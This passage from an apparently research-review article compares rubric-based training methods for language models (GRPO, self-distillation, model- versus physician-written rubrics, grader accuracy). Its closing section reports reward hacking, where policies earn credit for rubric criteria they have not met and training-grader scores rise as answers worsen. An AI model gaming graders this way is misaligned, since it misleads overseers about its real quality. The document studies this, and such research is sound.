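| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 48.4 | 91.6 | 51.5 | 83.6 |

Only the rubric's text changed between the two conditions, so the gains are the most direct measure available of what a rubric contains. The smallest model with the rubric easily beat the largest one without it.

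The gains, though, mix the effect of supplying facts with the effect of showing which facts earn points. One of the medical rubrics, with 30 criteria, is about thyrotoxic periodic paralysis, in which people with an overactive thyroid have attacks of muscle weakness. The first criterion requires a definition and also supplies it (episodic weakness caused by low potassium). Another lists the groups of people most often affected. A model with no information about the condition could copy all this into its answer. Even a model that could already describe the condition well would gain, because the rubric shows which of the many things it could mention would earn points.

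### Training without a grader

Rezaei and colleagues' method, rubric-guided self-distillation, starts with two copies of the same model. The student receives only the prompt, while the teacher also receives the rubric and an instruction to satisfy its criteria without referring to them. The teacher's weights stay frozen throughout training.

The student writes one answer. The teacher then reads that answer from left to right and, at every position, gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the loss

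$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid q, R, y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $R$ the rubric, $y$ the student's answer of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ the part of it before position $t$. The student is $\pi_\theta$ and the frozen teacher is $\pi_0$. $D$ is a clipped form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The loss is the average divergence between the student and the teacher over all the tokens of the student's own answer.

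Suppose the student is answering the bicarbonate example and is about to write the amount the patient should receive first. It assigns 780 a probability of 70% and 150 almost none. The teacher, given the rubric, assigns 150 a probability of 85%. Training raises the student's probability for 150 even though the student has never written that number.

A student that imitates the teacher can also learn to cite criteria it can't see. The two Qwen3 models reason at length before they answer, and in 70 to 73% of the medical cases the teacher's reasoning mentioned the rubric despite the instruction not to, often going through the criteria by number. Rezaei and colleagues therefore left the reasoning out of the loss, which improved scores by 2 to 4 points.

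They compared the method with GRPO on the same prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and GPT-5.4 as the held-out grader. The table gives the average gain over the untrained model across the four models.

| Test | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medical | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| HealthBench | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| RubricHub, science | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| ResearchQA | 6.1 | 6.3 |

Self-distillation gained 6.1 points across the two medical tests, and GRPO gained 5.9. Across the two science tests, they gained 4.9 and 4.5. Rezaei and colleagues rightly treat this as a tie, because most configurations had only one training run, each test had only 300 prompts, and for every run they picked the checkpoint with the best RubricHub score. When they repeated one configuration with three random seeds, its best scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

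The tie matters more for the authorship claim than a win for either method would. Self-distillation used no grader and no stronger model, so its gain can only have come from the rubric's text and what the model already knew. Gains of this size evidently don't require a knowledgeable grader.

But on RubricHub, the self-distilled models recovered only part of the gain from reading the rubric, about 20% in medicine and 11% in science. By the same calculation, GRPO recovered about 16% and 9%. These fractions are rough because a stricter grader marked the trained models, and on different prompts.

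A result near 100% is also unlikely, because a model with the rubric in its prompt has the criteria for the question it is answering, while the trained student has to infer them for new questions. The student can keep habits that suit many questions and facts that come up repeatedly, but it can't predict that a particular author wanted a list of the groups most affected. Testing it again on its training prompts would help show how much of each rubric's specific content it had learned.

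### Reference answers and stronger graders

To test whether a teacher could use a good answer instead of a rubric, Rezaei and colleagues had the untrained model write an answer with the rubric in view, then gave the teacher that answer. On medical prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 34.0 with the answer and 36.8 with the rubric, while the 3B model scored 25.3 and 27.4. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that a single answer may omit some criteria and commits the teacher to one way of explaining things. Little can be inferred from this comparison about expert-written answers, since the model wrote these itself.

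*Rethinking Reward Supervision* made a similar comparison with existing reference answers. It trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. In the first, a model learned to write rubrics from the question alone, guided by a copy of itself that could also see the reference answer. In the second, those rubrics guided the teacher. The resulting policy averaged 70.6 on six science benchmarks, compared with 69.7 when the teacher saw the reference answer instead. The rubric's advantage is small in both studies, but it appears for all three models.

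The choice of grader still affected GRPO. When Rezaei and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, Qwen-2.5-7B's science score rose from 36.3 to 39.2, well above the 35.9 from self-distillation. Its medicine score rose from 35.5 to 36.7, about level with self-distillation. The rubrics were the same, so the extra 2.9 points in science came from the grader or from chance. If the result holds up, the rubric's author did not set the limit in the GPT-4o-mini run.

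### Conflicting results for self-distillation

Other groups have tried to distil rubrics into a model using a copy of the model as the teacher, and their results disagree. The table gives average gains over the untrained model on each group's own benchmarks. GRPO uses rubric-based rewards.

| Work | Policy | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues, medical | Four Qwen models | +5.9 | +6.1 |
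| Rezaei and colleagues, science | Four Qwen models | +4.5 | +4.9 |
| *Rethinking Reward Supervision* | Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | +4.7 |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | +3.8 | −3.0 |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | +4.9 | −4.1 |

Xia and colleagues tested plain self-distillation as a baseline for their own method, and it made both models worse on average. Scores fell mostly on prompts unlike those in training. Qwen3-4B improved slightly on held-out prompts from the medical training set, from 55.8 to 56.6, but fell from 65.7 to 55.8 on HealthBench. Self-distillation was also weak on HealthBench in Rezaei and colleagues' tests, where Qwen3-4B gained nothing from it but gained 3.4 points from GRPO.

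Differences in training may explain much of the rest. Xia and colleagues used a different divergence and tested every model after 400 steps, while Rezaei and colleagues chose the best checkpoint. Training on a teacher's token-by-token feedback seems to require more care than training on a score, and it may not generalize as well to other kinds of prompts.

### What a score leaves out

GRPO can't reinforce a fact until the policy states it. If the policy states a needed fact once in 1,000 answers, a group of 16 has about a 1.6% chance of containing it, so the criterion for that fact has no effect on most passes through the data. Five passes raise the chance to about 7.7%, if that rate stays the same. The policy would have to answer the same prompt about 700 times for an even chance of stating the fact at least once. When one answer does state it and scores higher than the other 15, which all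 score the same, the effect is large, because that answer's advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87.

Xia and colleagues counted how often this happens. They call a criterion unexplored if no answer in the group meets it. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with groups of eight answers, 70 to 92% of prompts had at least one unexplored criterion, and those prompts had two to four on average. Training hardly reduced the share of affected prompts. For Qwen3-1.7B on medical prompts, it stayed at about 91% throughout. The count depends somewhat on the grader. On the same answers to 64 prompts, GPT-4o-mini found unexplored criteria for 75% of prompts and GPT-5.6-luna for 88%.

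The suppressed criteria described earlier, which some answers meet but GRPO works against, appeared in 25 to 30% of medical prompts and 6 to 8% of science prompts. An earlier abstract of *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* (Xia and colleagues) gave the share as over 57%, so the figure evidently depends heavily on how they are counted.

The policy can meet many of the criteria it misses under GRPO. When Xia and colleagues showed the same model its previous answer and the criteria it had missed, the best of four new attempts met between 43% and 64% of them, depending on the model and subject. The scoring method was the obstacle to meeting those criteria. The model still missed the rest after reading them. Some may have been vague, and others may have asked for a fact without supplying it.

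CriPO keeps GRPO and adds one correction for unexplored criteria and another for suppressed criteria. For unexplored criteria, a copy of the model is given the best answer in the group and up to three missing criteria. The policy learns from the copy's probabilities, but only at the tokens where they differ most from its own. For suppressed criteria, another copy is instructed to remove whatever meets the criterion. The tokens this copy is most likely to change show which passage to protect, and GRPO then either leaves those tokens alone or gently reinforces them.

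CriPO averaged 72.4 with Qwen3-4B, compared with 69.1 for GRPO. Two other methods, RuscaRL and HeRL, let the policy see rubric criteria while it writes some of its training answers, and they averaged 71.2 and 70.7. All three do better than GRPO with the same rubrics and grader, which suggests that sampling holds GRPO back. But even with CriPO's correction for unexplored criteria, most test prompts still had at least one. The share of such prompts fell by only 2.8 points more than with GRPO in medicine, and 5.5 points more in science.

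### The information in a reward

The same loss can be measured in bits. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper about written feedback on reasoning, uses the standard result from information theory that a reward can carry no more information than its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A reward of either 0 or 1 therefore carries at most one bit.

A rubric score carries more information. With the weights of Gunjal and colleagues, the seven verdicts for the bicarbonate question can add up to 34 different totals, so the score of one answer carries at most $\log_2 34$, or about 5.1 bits. In practice, scores carry less because some totals are much more common than others. If only one answer in 1,000 states the right dose, the verdict on that criterion is nearly always "no" and carries about 0.011 bits on average.

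*SRPO* (2026) states that a final reward supplies a fixed number of bits however long the answer is, while distillation supplies more bits as the number of tokens grows. At the end of medical training with self-distillation, Qwen-2.5-7B's answers were roughly 700 tokens long, so each one gave the student about 700 sets of target probabilities, compared with one number per answer under GRPO.

At most positions, the teacher agrees with the student and there is little to learn, so distillation doesn't teach hundreds of times more. In a batch that Xia and colleagues examined, about a third of the tokens accounted for 95% of the disagreement. Some of that disagreement is about wording, which no criterion mentions. In experiments by Rezaei and colleagues, self-distillation matched GRPO after the same number of training steps, although GRPO needed 16 answers per prompt and self-distillation only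 one.

The two kinds of signal seem to work best in sequence. *OPD Before RL* used Qwen2.5-32B with the rubric in view to teach smaller students, then continued with GRPO. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on a scale up to 1:

| Training | HealthBench | ResearchQA | RubricHub Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.651 |
| Distillation only | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.705 |
| Imitation of the teacher's written answers, then GRPO | 0.607 | 0.721 | 0.815 |
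| Distillation, then GRPO | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.829 |

GPT-4o-mini graded these answers under strict rules and had to quote a passage before it could give credit for content. Under those rules, distillation alone beat GRPO alone in science, although it had trailed on all three benchmarks when the training grader scored the answers. Combining the two methods gave the best results on every benchmark. One plausible reason is that distillation makes useful answers common enough for GRPO to find them. But the combined runs also had a larger teacher and more training, so the order of the stages can't explain all of the improvement.

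### Rubrics drawn from a teacher's answers

Token-level distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal. *Rubric-based On-policy Distillation* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that uses rubrics instead. Hong and colleagues later revised and retitled the paper.

For each prompt, the teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight. The teacher then reads all twelve and writes 4 to 12 weighted criteria, favouring merits that its own answers have and most of the student's lack. Each criterion must be checkable from a single answer, and none may require the teacher's particular method. The teacher then grades the student's answers without seeing its own, and GRPO trains the student on those grades.

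The main experiments used GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student. The student was trained and tested both with and without a reasoning phase before its answers. HMMT is another maths competition. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Student before, no reasoning | After | Student before, with reasoning | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 24.2 | 65.0 | 70.4 | 75.4 | 80.8 |
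| AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 68.8 | 67.1 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 10.4 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 39.2 | 43.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 7.1 | 41.7 | 48.8 | 54.2 | 57.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7 | 36.5 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 78.7 |
| HealthBench | 83.3 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 86.9 | 92.8 |

The student outscores its teacher only on AIME 2025 with reasoning, and the difference could easily be chance. With 16 attempts at each of the 30 problems, the student got 330 of 480 answers right and the teacher got 322. Fang and colleagues took this as a sign that the method brings out abilities beyond imitation of the teacher. The revised version of their paper moves the result to an appendix.

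The teacher's knowledge probably contributed little to the largest gains in the table. Training raised the student's score without reasoning on AIME 2024 from 24.2% to 65.0%, but the untrained student already scored 70.4% when it was allowed to reason first. The same pattern holds on the other three maths tests. Training without a reasoning phase may mostly have elicited an ability the model already had, by teaching it to work through problems within its answers.

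The results with reasoning are a better test. There the student closed about two thirds of the gap to its teacher on the maths tests, but only 1.5 of 25 points on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on scientific facts. GPT-5.2 evidently had plenty of knowledge that its rubrics didn't convey, though rubrics for one set of science questions could hardly have included the facts needed for another.

Nor is it clear how much the student learned from the content of the teacher's answers. Hong and colleagues varied what GPT-5.2 could see when it wrote the rubrics, without reasoning and on AIME 2024:

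| What the author saw besides the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.8% |
| The teacher's answers | 61.4% |
| The student's answers | 62.3% |
| Both, with four teacher answers | 65.0% |
| Both, with one teacher answer | 47.1% |

Adding four teacher answers to the student's gained less than 3 points, or 13 attempts out of 480. Adding only one teacher answer did serious harm, presumably because the criteria then followed a single route to the solution and penalized other valid ones.

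Still, the student learned more from these rubric scores than from the teacher's probabilities, even though the scores carry far less information per answer. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher, token-by-token distillation raised the average on the four maths tests to 32.8%, compared with 45.9% for rubrics. To find out why, Hong and colleagues measured how often each signal ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, using 3,120 answers to AIME problems. The rubric score did so 90% of the time and the teacher's probabilities 35%, which is worse than guessing. The teacher in this comparison saw neither a rubric nor a solution, so its probabilities mainly reflected how it would have worded an answer.

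Fang and colleagues also trained a weaker student, Gemma3-4B. GPT-5.2 wrote the rubrics and graded the answers for both Gemma and Qwen3-4B. Without reasoning, Gemma's average on the four maths tests rose from 6.9% to 8.4%, while Qwen's rose from 15.6% to 49.3%. Gemma rarely solved these problems before training, so its groups of eight answers would seldom have included a good one to reinforce. It also had no reasoning mode.

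## What human authors put in rubrics that models leave out

On medical prompts, policies trained on model-written rubrics did about as well as policies trained on physicians' rubrics. But in *RubricBench*, where models only had to pick the better of two answers, they were right about 26 percentage points more often with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves.

### Judging misleading pairs

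The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, each labeled with the answer people preferred. Just over a third are general chat, and most of the rest concern coding or science. Its makers kept only difficult pairs. A pair qualified if the prompt combined several requirements, if the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident, or if the reasoning contained errors that the final answer didn't reveal.

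Nine annotators, including practitioners and doctoral students in computer science, wrote the rubrics. Two people worked independently on each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. Most rubrics had four to six yes-or-no criteria.

Seven models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

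| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than guessing, which shows how misleading the pairs are. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from writing a rubric first, but the other six judges gained only 3.5 on average. The human rubrics then added at least 22 points for every judge.

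### Is writing criteria the bottleneck?

*RubricBench* concludes that judges fail mainly because they write poor criteria, and much less because they apply criteria badly. Its best evidence comes from a test on 100 pairs that varied both the rubric and the evaluator. Human evaluators chose correctly 92% of the time with human rubrics but only 61% with Gemini's. With the same two sets of rubrics, Gemini scored 83% and 54%. Switching from human rubrics to Gemini's therefore lowered accuracy by about 30 points, while switching from human evaluators to Gemini lowered it by 7 to 9.

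More computation didn't help the models write better rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled four rubrics per prompt and 46.8% when it sampled 32. But Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own full list.

Under the protocol, human annotators wrote rubrics from the prompt alone, without seeing the two answers, so they could not gain an unfair advantage by writing criteria to separate them. However, the researchers later checked some rubrics against other model answers to make sure the criteria separated good answers from bad ones. An author could have learned from those other answers how models tend to go wrong, but not which of the original two people preferred. The human rubrics also benefited from having two authors and a reviewer.

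The choice of pairs probably matters more. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite write rubrics for several other benchmarks, including RM-Bench. On RM-Bench's safety questions, a grader using those rubrics picked the better answer 89.9% of the time. On the safety pairs in *RubricBench*, Gemini-3-Flash scored 25 to 29% with its own rubrics. The models and graders differ, but that can hardly explain a gap of 60 points. The 26-point figure is therefore good evidence about pairs meant to fool a judge, but it probably overstates the gap on ordinary ones.

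### Criteria that don't need specialist knowledge

One user asks for Java code that converts any SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and wants it to "handle all the cases". The human rubric requires the answer to say that this is unrealistic and to state which cases it covers. The model's rubric requires full coverage and a particular software library that the user never mentioned. Using the model's rubric, the judge rejected an honest partial solution and accepted code that was falsely described as complete.

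Another user asks how much 120,000 will grow to in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric gives credit for asking for the rate, while the model-written one checks the arithmetic for whatever rate is used in the answer.

A capable model surely knows that savings depend on an interest rate, but it did not make this a criterion. The rubric was limited by the model's sense of what the user needed, not by its knowledge, which is what the authorship claim is about.

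The size of the gap in each subject fits this reading. With one method of writing rubrics, Gemini-3-Flash trailed the human rubrics by 11 points on instruction following, where the prompt usually contains the requirements. The gap was 19 points in science, 28 in chat and 29 in coding. In safety it was 66 points, because model-written rubrics often rewarded compliance when the human rubric required refusal.

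The rubric-writing methods in the comparison recovered only 26 to 54% of the human criteria. Between 54 and 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubric, and the researchers call these hallucinations. The term seems too harsh, since a criterion can be sensible even if these annotators didn't think of it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated a sample of criteria, it found only 17.9% of the model-written ones irrelevant, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. It would help to know how often two human authors agree.

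### What physicians add

Expert knowledge plays a larger part in medicine. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for HealthBench conversations and compared them with the physicians' rubrics. By one measure, Qwen missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of Qwen's criteria matched none of the physicians'. These rates depend heavily on how close a match has to be. With a looser threshold, only 9% of Qwen's criteria went unmatched.

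In one of the conversations, a woman in labor at a rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. Qwen's rubric rewards urgent transfer and a list of warning signs. The physician's rubric rewards both, along with advice on what to do while waiting for transport and how to travel without an ambulance. It also deducts points for suggesting maneuvers she can't perform on herself.

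The table sorts some of the criteria by kind. The priority row comes from the database example in *RubricBench*, and the other four come from the labor conversation.

| Kind of criterion | In the human rubric | Closest item in the model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Names complications such as breech position and cord prolapse | Names heavy bleeding, fetal distress and prolonged labor |
| Procedure | Explains what to do about specific complications before transfer | None |
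| Priority | Admits that handling every case is unrealistic | Requires complete coverage |
| Typical error | Penalizes maneuvers the woman can't perform herself | Mentions interventions that need missing equipment |
| Local convention | Penalizes herbal steam, such as eucalyptus or neem, for fever | None |

Models seem to write their best rubrics for factual questions. Yang and colleagues compared rubrics written by different models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader throughout. On JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, the grader was right 62.1% of the time with rubrics by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 85.4% with rubrics by GLM-5.1, presumably because a stronger model can work out the correct answer and write it into the rubric. This is some of the clearest support for the authorship claim, although it concerns judging and not training. GLM-5.1's advantage disappeared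 on a set of difficult chat questions, where there was less to look up or calculate. The grader was right 74.7% of the time with Gemini's rubrics and 72.6% with GLM-5.1's.

Models are also good at including requirements that the prompt states, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs. They more often omit procedures, which take practical experience, and errors that a particular reader might make or a particular model might produce. Some of the physicians' penalties are so specific that the physician may have been reacting to a model's actual answer, in which case part of what looks like expertise is familiarity with how models fail.

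Human-written rubrics have faults too. The physician's rubric for the labor question awards 7 points for mentioning that light pressure can help in prolonged labor but deducts 10 points for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions, so an answer could easily trigger both criteria.

Qwen's rubric has a worse fault in its scoring. Five of its ten criteria describe good behavior, such as not downplaying the urgency, but carry negative points. An answer that met all ten would earn 17 points and lose 17. This fault was probably common in Qwen's rubrics, because answers written by physicians averaged −0.035 under them and 0.366 under the physicians' own. When Qwen was given example rubrics from unrelated conversations before writing its own, the average rose to 0.397. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from Qwen misusing the scoring format.

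Examples from similar conversations helped further. The rank correlation between scores from Qwen's rubrics and the physicians' was 0.43 with no examples, 0.47 with random ones and 0.55 with relevant ones. Rubrics that physicians write for one patient are evidently useful for others, but even at 0.55, Qwen's rubrics and the physicians' rank many answers differently.

### Teaching models to write better rubrics

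A model can also learn what matters by comparing a good answer with a bad one. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues gave a model pairs of preferred and rejected answers and asked it for criteria that explained the preference. They kept only the rubrics that led the same model to choose the preferred answer. They then used the remaining data to train one copy of Qwen3-8B to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge answers with them.

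Together, the trained copies averaged 70.1% on a set of judging benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for the untrained model doing both jobs. The gain could come from the rubrics or the judge. The preferences didn't come from experts either. In medicine and science, for example, two other models ranked the answers.

Liu and colleagues then used their judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.7 for the policy trained with the best rival judge. The trained judges had beaten the untrained one by 16.5 points at judging HealthBench answers, which means that much of the improvement in judging did not carry over to the policy.

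Yang and colleagues had a model look for loopholes in its own rubrics. The model writes an answer that passes every criterion but is still bad, such as one that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a second check confirms the flaw, the model revises the rubric so the answer fails and tries again, for up to seven rounds.

With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in all the writing and reviewing roles, the revised rubrics raised average judging accuracy from 70.1% to 77.1%. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the model described possible flaws without writing a bad answer. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain didn't come from longer lists. Models can evidently anticipate typical errors much better when they have a concrete bad answer to examine, even without a more knowledgeable author.

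The revised rubrics also helped in training. The researchers used GRPO to train three Qwen models on about 2,000 prompts from real conversations. On BiGGen-Bench, a general test of open-ended answers, the original rubrics added 0.2 to 0.8 points and the revised ones added 2.0 to 3.9. These gains are small, but most of the improvement came from the revisions. None of the comparisons included human-written rubrics, so it isn't clear how much of the gap to human authors the revisions closed.

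### Turning experts' feedback into a rubric

Experts can contribute to rubrics without writing them. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to reword search queries. Experts graded about 100 reworded queries and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria: whether a query keeps the original meaning, names the important people and things, is specific, and is well formed.

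When the reward was based only on search results, 71.9% of questions had an answer among the top three results, the same as with no rewording. Adding the experts' rubric raised this to 74.0%. For the top ten results, the trained model reached 83.9%, barely above the 83.3% for the original questions. The abstract's figure of up to 6% for the top three is relative to a simpler reward that made the model worse than no rewording.

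Even the small gain may have little to do with expertise. A language model could easily have proposed the same four criteria, and Bansal and colleagues didn't compare them with a model-written rubric. They also tested the method on general-knowledge questions, where financial experts have no particular advantage.

### Why training narrows the gap

Judging a misleading pair is harder than most grading during training. The answers in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so they tend to be similar in length and format, which leaves fewer superficial differences to mislead a grader. Researchers could check this by repeating the three conditions of *RubricBench* on pairs of answers from a policy in training. If this explanation is right, human rubrics should add much less than 26 points on those pairs.

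Weak rewards can also add up over many steps. If a judge picks the better of two answers with probability $p$ and training moves the policy towards its choice, the average push towards better answers is proportional to $2p - 1$. The push is 0.16 at 58% accuracy and 0.70 at 85%, so the weaker rubric would make training slower without changing its direction. At 25%, the figure for safety pairs, the push is −0.5 and training would make the policy worse. The advantage of human rubrics should therefore be largest on prompts where a model's rubric rewards the wrong thing. The evidence so far is mixed, since Lyu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's draft rubrics led to better scores on medical safety and ethics than the physicians' revisions did.

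A benchmark may also fail to test what the human criteria teach. A policy trained on the model's rubric for the database question would be rewarded for bluffing, but its scores would drop only on a benchmark that includes impossible requests. The same applies to questions with missing information.

The models that judged misleading pairs wrote their rubrics from the prompt alone, whereas some of the models that wrote rubrics in the training comparisons also had a reference answer. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o had no reference answer and its rubrics still did almost as well as the physicians'.

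A more direct experiment would train two policies on the prompts in *RubricBench* with the same grader, one using the human rubrics and the other using model-written ones. The benchmark has just over half as many prompts as Yang and colleagues used for training, which should be enough to detect a large difference. Testing both policies on new prompts, some ordinary and some impossible or incomplete, would show whether the human criteria matter in training only where a model's criteria mislead.

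## When the grader fails to apply what the author wrote

Under GRPO, a rubric affects the policy only through the grader's verdicts. If those verdicts are often wrong, the grader's ability limits training, however good the rubric is. This is the main alternative to the claim that rubric authorship is the limit, and the evidence supports part of it. A weak grader can use an answer key well, but it sometimes ignores a key that contradicts the answer it would have given. A policy can also learn to earn credit for criteria it hasn't met.

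### What an answer key does for a weak judge

Zheng and colleagues (2023) used MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, to study how well models judge other models' answers. The judges struggled with maths, reasoning and coding, and agreed with people more often when they also saw a model-written reference answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked MT-Bench's references for 40 maths and reasoning questions and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One reference gives the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, but the correct area is 3.

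Krumdick's team corrected these references and added 160 business and finance questions with answers by human experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and financial analysts marked the answers. Five of the models then acted as judges and had to pick the one correct answer in each pair. The table shows each judge's agreement with the analysts on only the questions that judge had itself answered wrongly, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

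| Judge | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On the questions GPT-4o could answer, it already reached 0.78 without a reference, and the human-written reference raised this only to 0.92. References therefore helped most where the judge lacked the knowledge, as we would expect if the authorship claim is correct.

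Krumdick and colleagues emphasize that Qwen2.5-7B with human-written references agreed with the analysts better than GPT-4o did with model-written ones. This is clearly true on the questions each judge had got wrong, where Qwen scored 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.16, although the two judges failed on different questions. On questions they could answer, GPT-4o with its own reference did better, scoring 0.86 to Qwen's 0.78. A good reference can supply knowledge that a small model lacks, but it doesn't make the model grade as carefully as a large one.

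References written by GPT-4o worked about as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed that they were correct. Slightly wrong references could be worse than unrelated ones because they led judges to reject correct answers. An author's mistakes can therefore reach the policy through a grader that relies on the reference. In a few cases, though, a judge identified the reference as wrong and did not follow it.

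### When the judge disagrees with the key

Overruling a wrong reference is useful, but a grader may also overrule a correct one that it judges to be wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely judges follow a reference by replacing correct answers with wrong ones. In one example, they replaced the original answer, the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, with either a plausible alternative, the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann, or a random person from the same dataset, Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer.

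The judges had to mark answers by the reference they received, whatever they thought of it. For each question, they should have accepted an answer that matched the new reference and rejected one that matched the old. A judge that ignored the new reference and kept to the original answer would get both wrong and score 0%, while one that rejected everything would score 50%. These are the results for some of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, in percent:

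| Judge | Before random replacement | After | Before plausible replacement | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 84.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

After random replacement, Llama-3.3-70B must have accepted at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference, because it would have scored at least 50% by rejecting them all. More often, judges rejected answers that matched the reference. Of the four datasets, SciQ had the largest drops in score. On PopQA, which consists mostly of "who" questions, GPT-4o lost 27 points with random replacements, while the other judges in the table each lost less than 14.

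Lee and colleagues write that all the judges lost substantial accuracy, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering also did far better than the version that doesn't. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones, and prompting for step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem. So the reasoning models' advantage probably comes from their training, though the experiment can't confirm that.

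The judges could evidently do the task, since their accuracy hardly changed when the replacement reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question. They failed mainly when the reference contradicted the answer they would have given.

The effect on training is easy to estimate. Suppose the grader gives credit with probability $t$ when an answer meets a criterion and with probability $f$ when it doesn't. If $\alpha$ is the criterion's share of the rubric's total weight, meeting it raises the expected reward by

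$$\alpha\,(t - f)$$

In the experiment with replaced references, $t - f$ is one less than twice the accuracy. For GPT-4o with plausible replacements on SciQ, it is 0.54, so the policy would receive about half the intended incentive to follow the author. For Llama-3.3-70B with random replacements, it is −0.28, so training would push the policy away from the author's answer.

An expert's surprising criterion is presumably more like a plausible replacement than a random one, so a grader's failure to apply it should usually weaken the author's influence without reversing it. Still, the possibility of such failures qualifies the bicarbonate example, because a grader that would have recommended 780 mEq could teach a policy to recommend 150 only if it gave credit for a dose that contradicts its own answer. Lee's team didn't test GPT-4o-mini, which graded many of the experiments in this field.

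### Scores that rise while answers get worse

Training makes a grader's mistakes more harmful because the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned points. Goel and colleagues stopped training their research planner early because scores from the training grader were still rising while scores from a stronger grader were not.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures this failure on each criterion. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any disagreement with the training grader had to come from how the models applied the criteria.

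Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, compared with 92% for GPT-OSS-120B in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly on the lenient side. In science, it wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of cases and wrongly withheld it in 4.4%.

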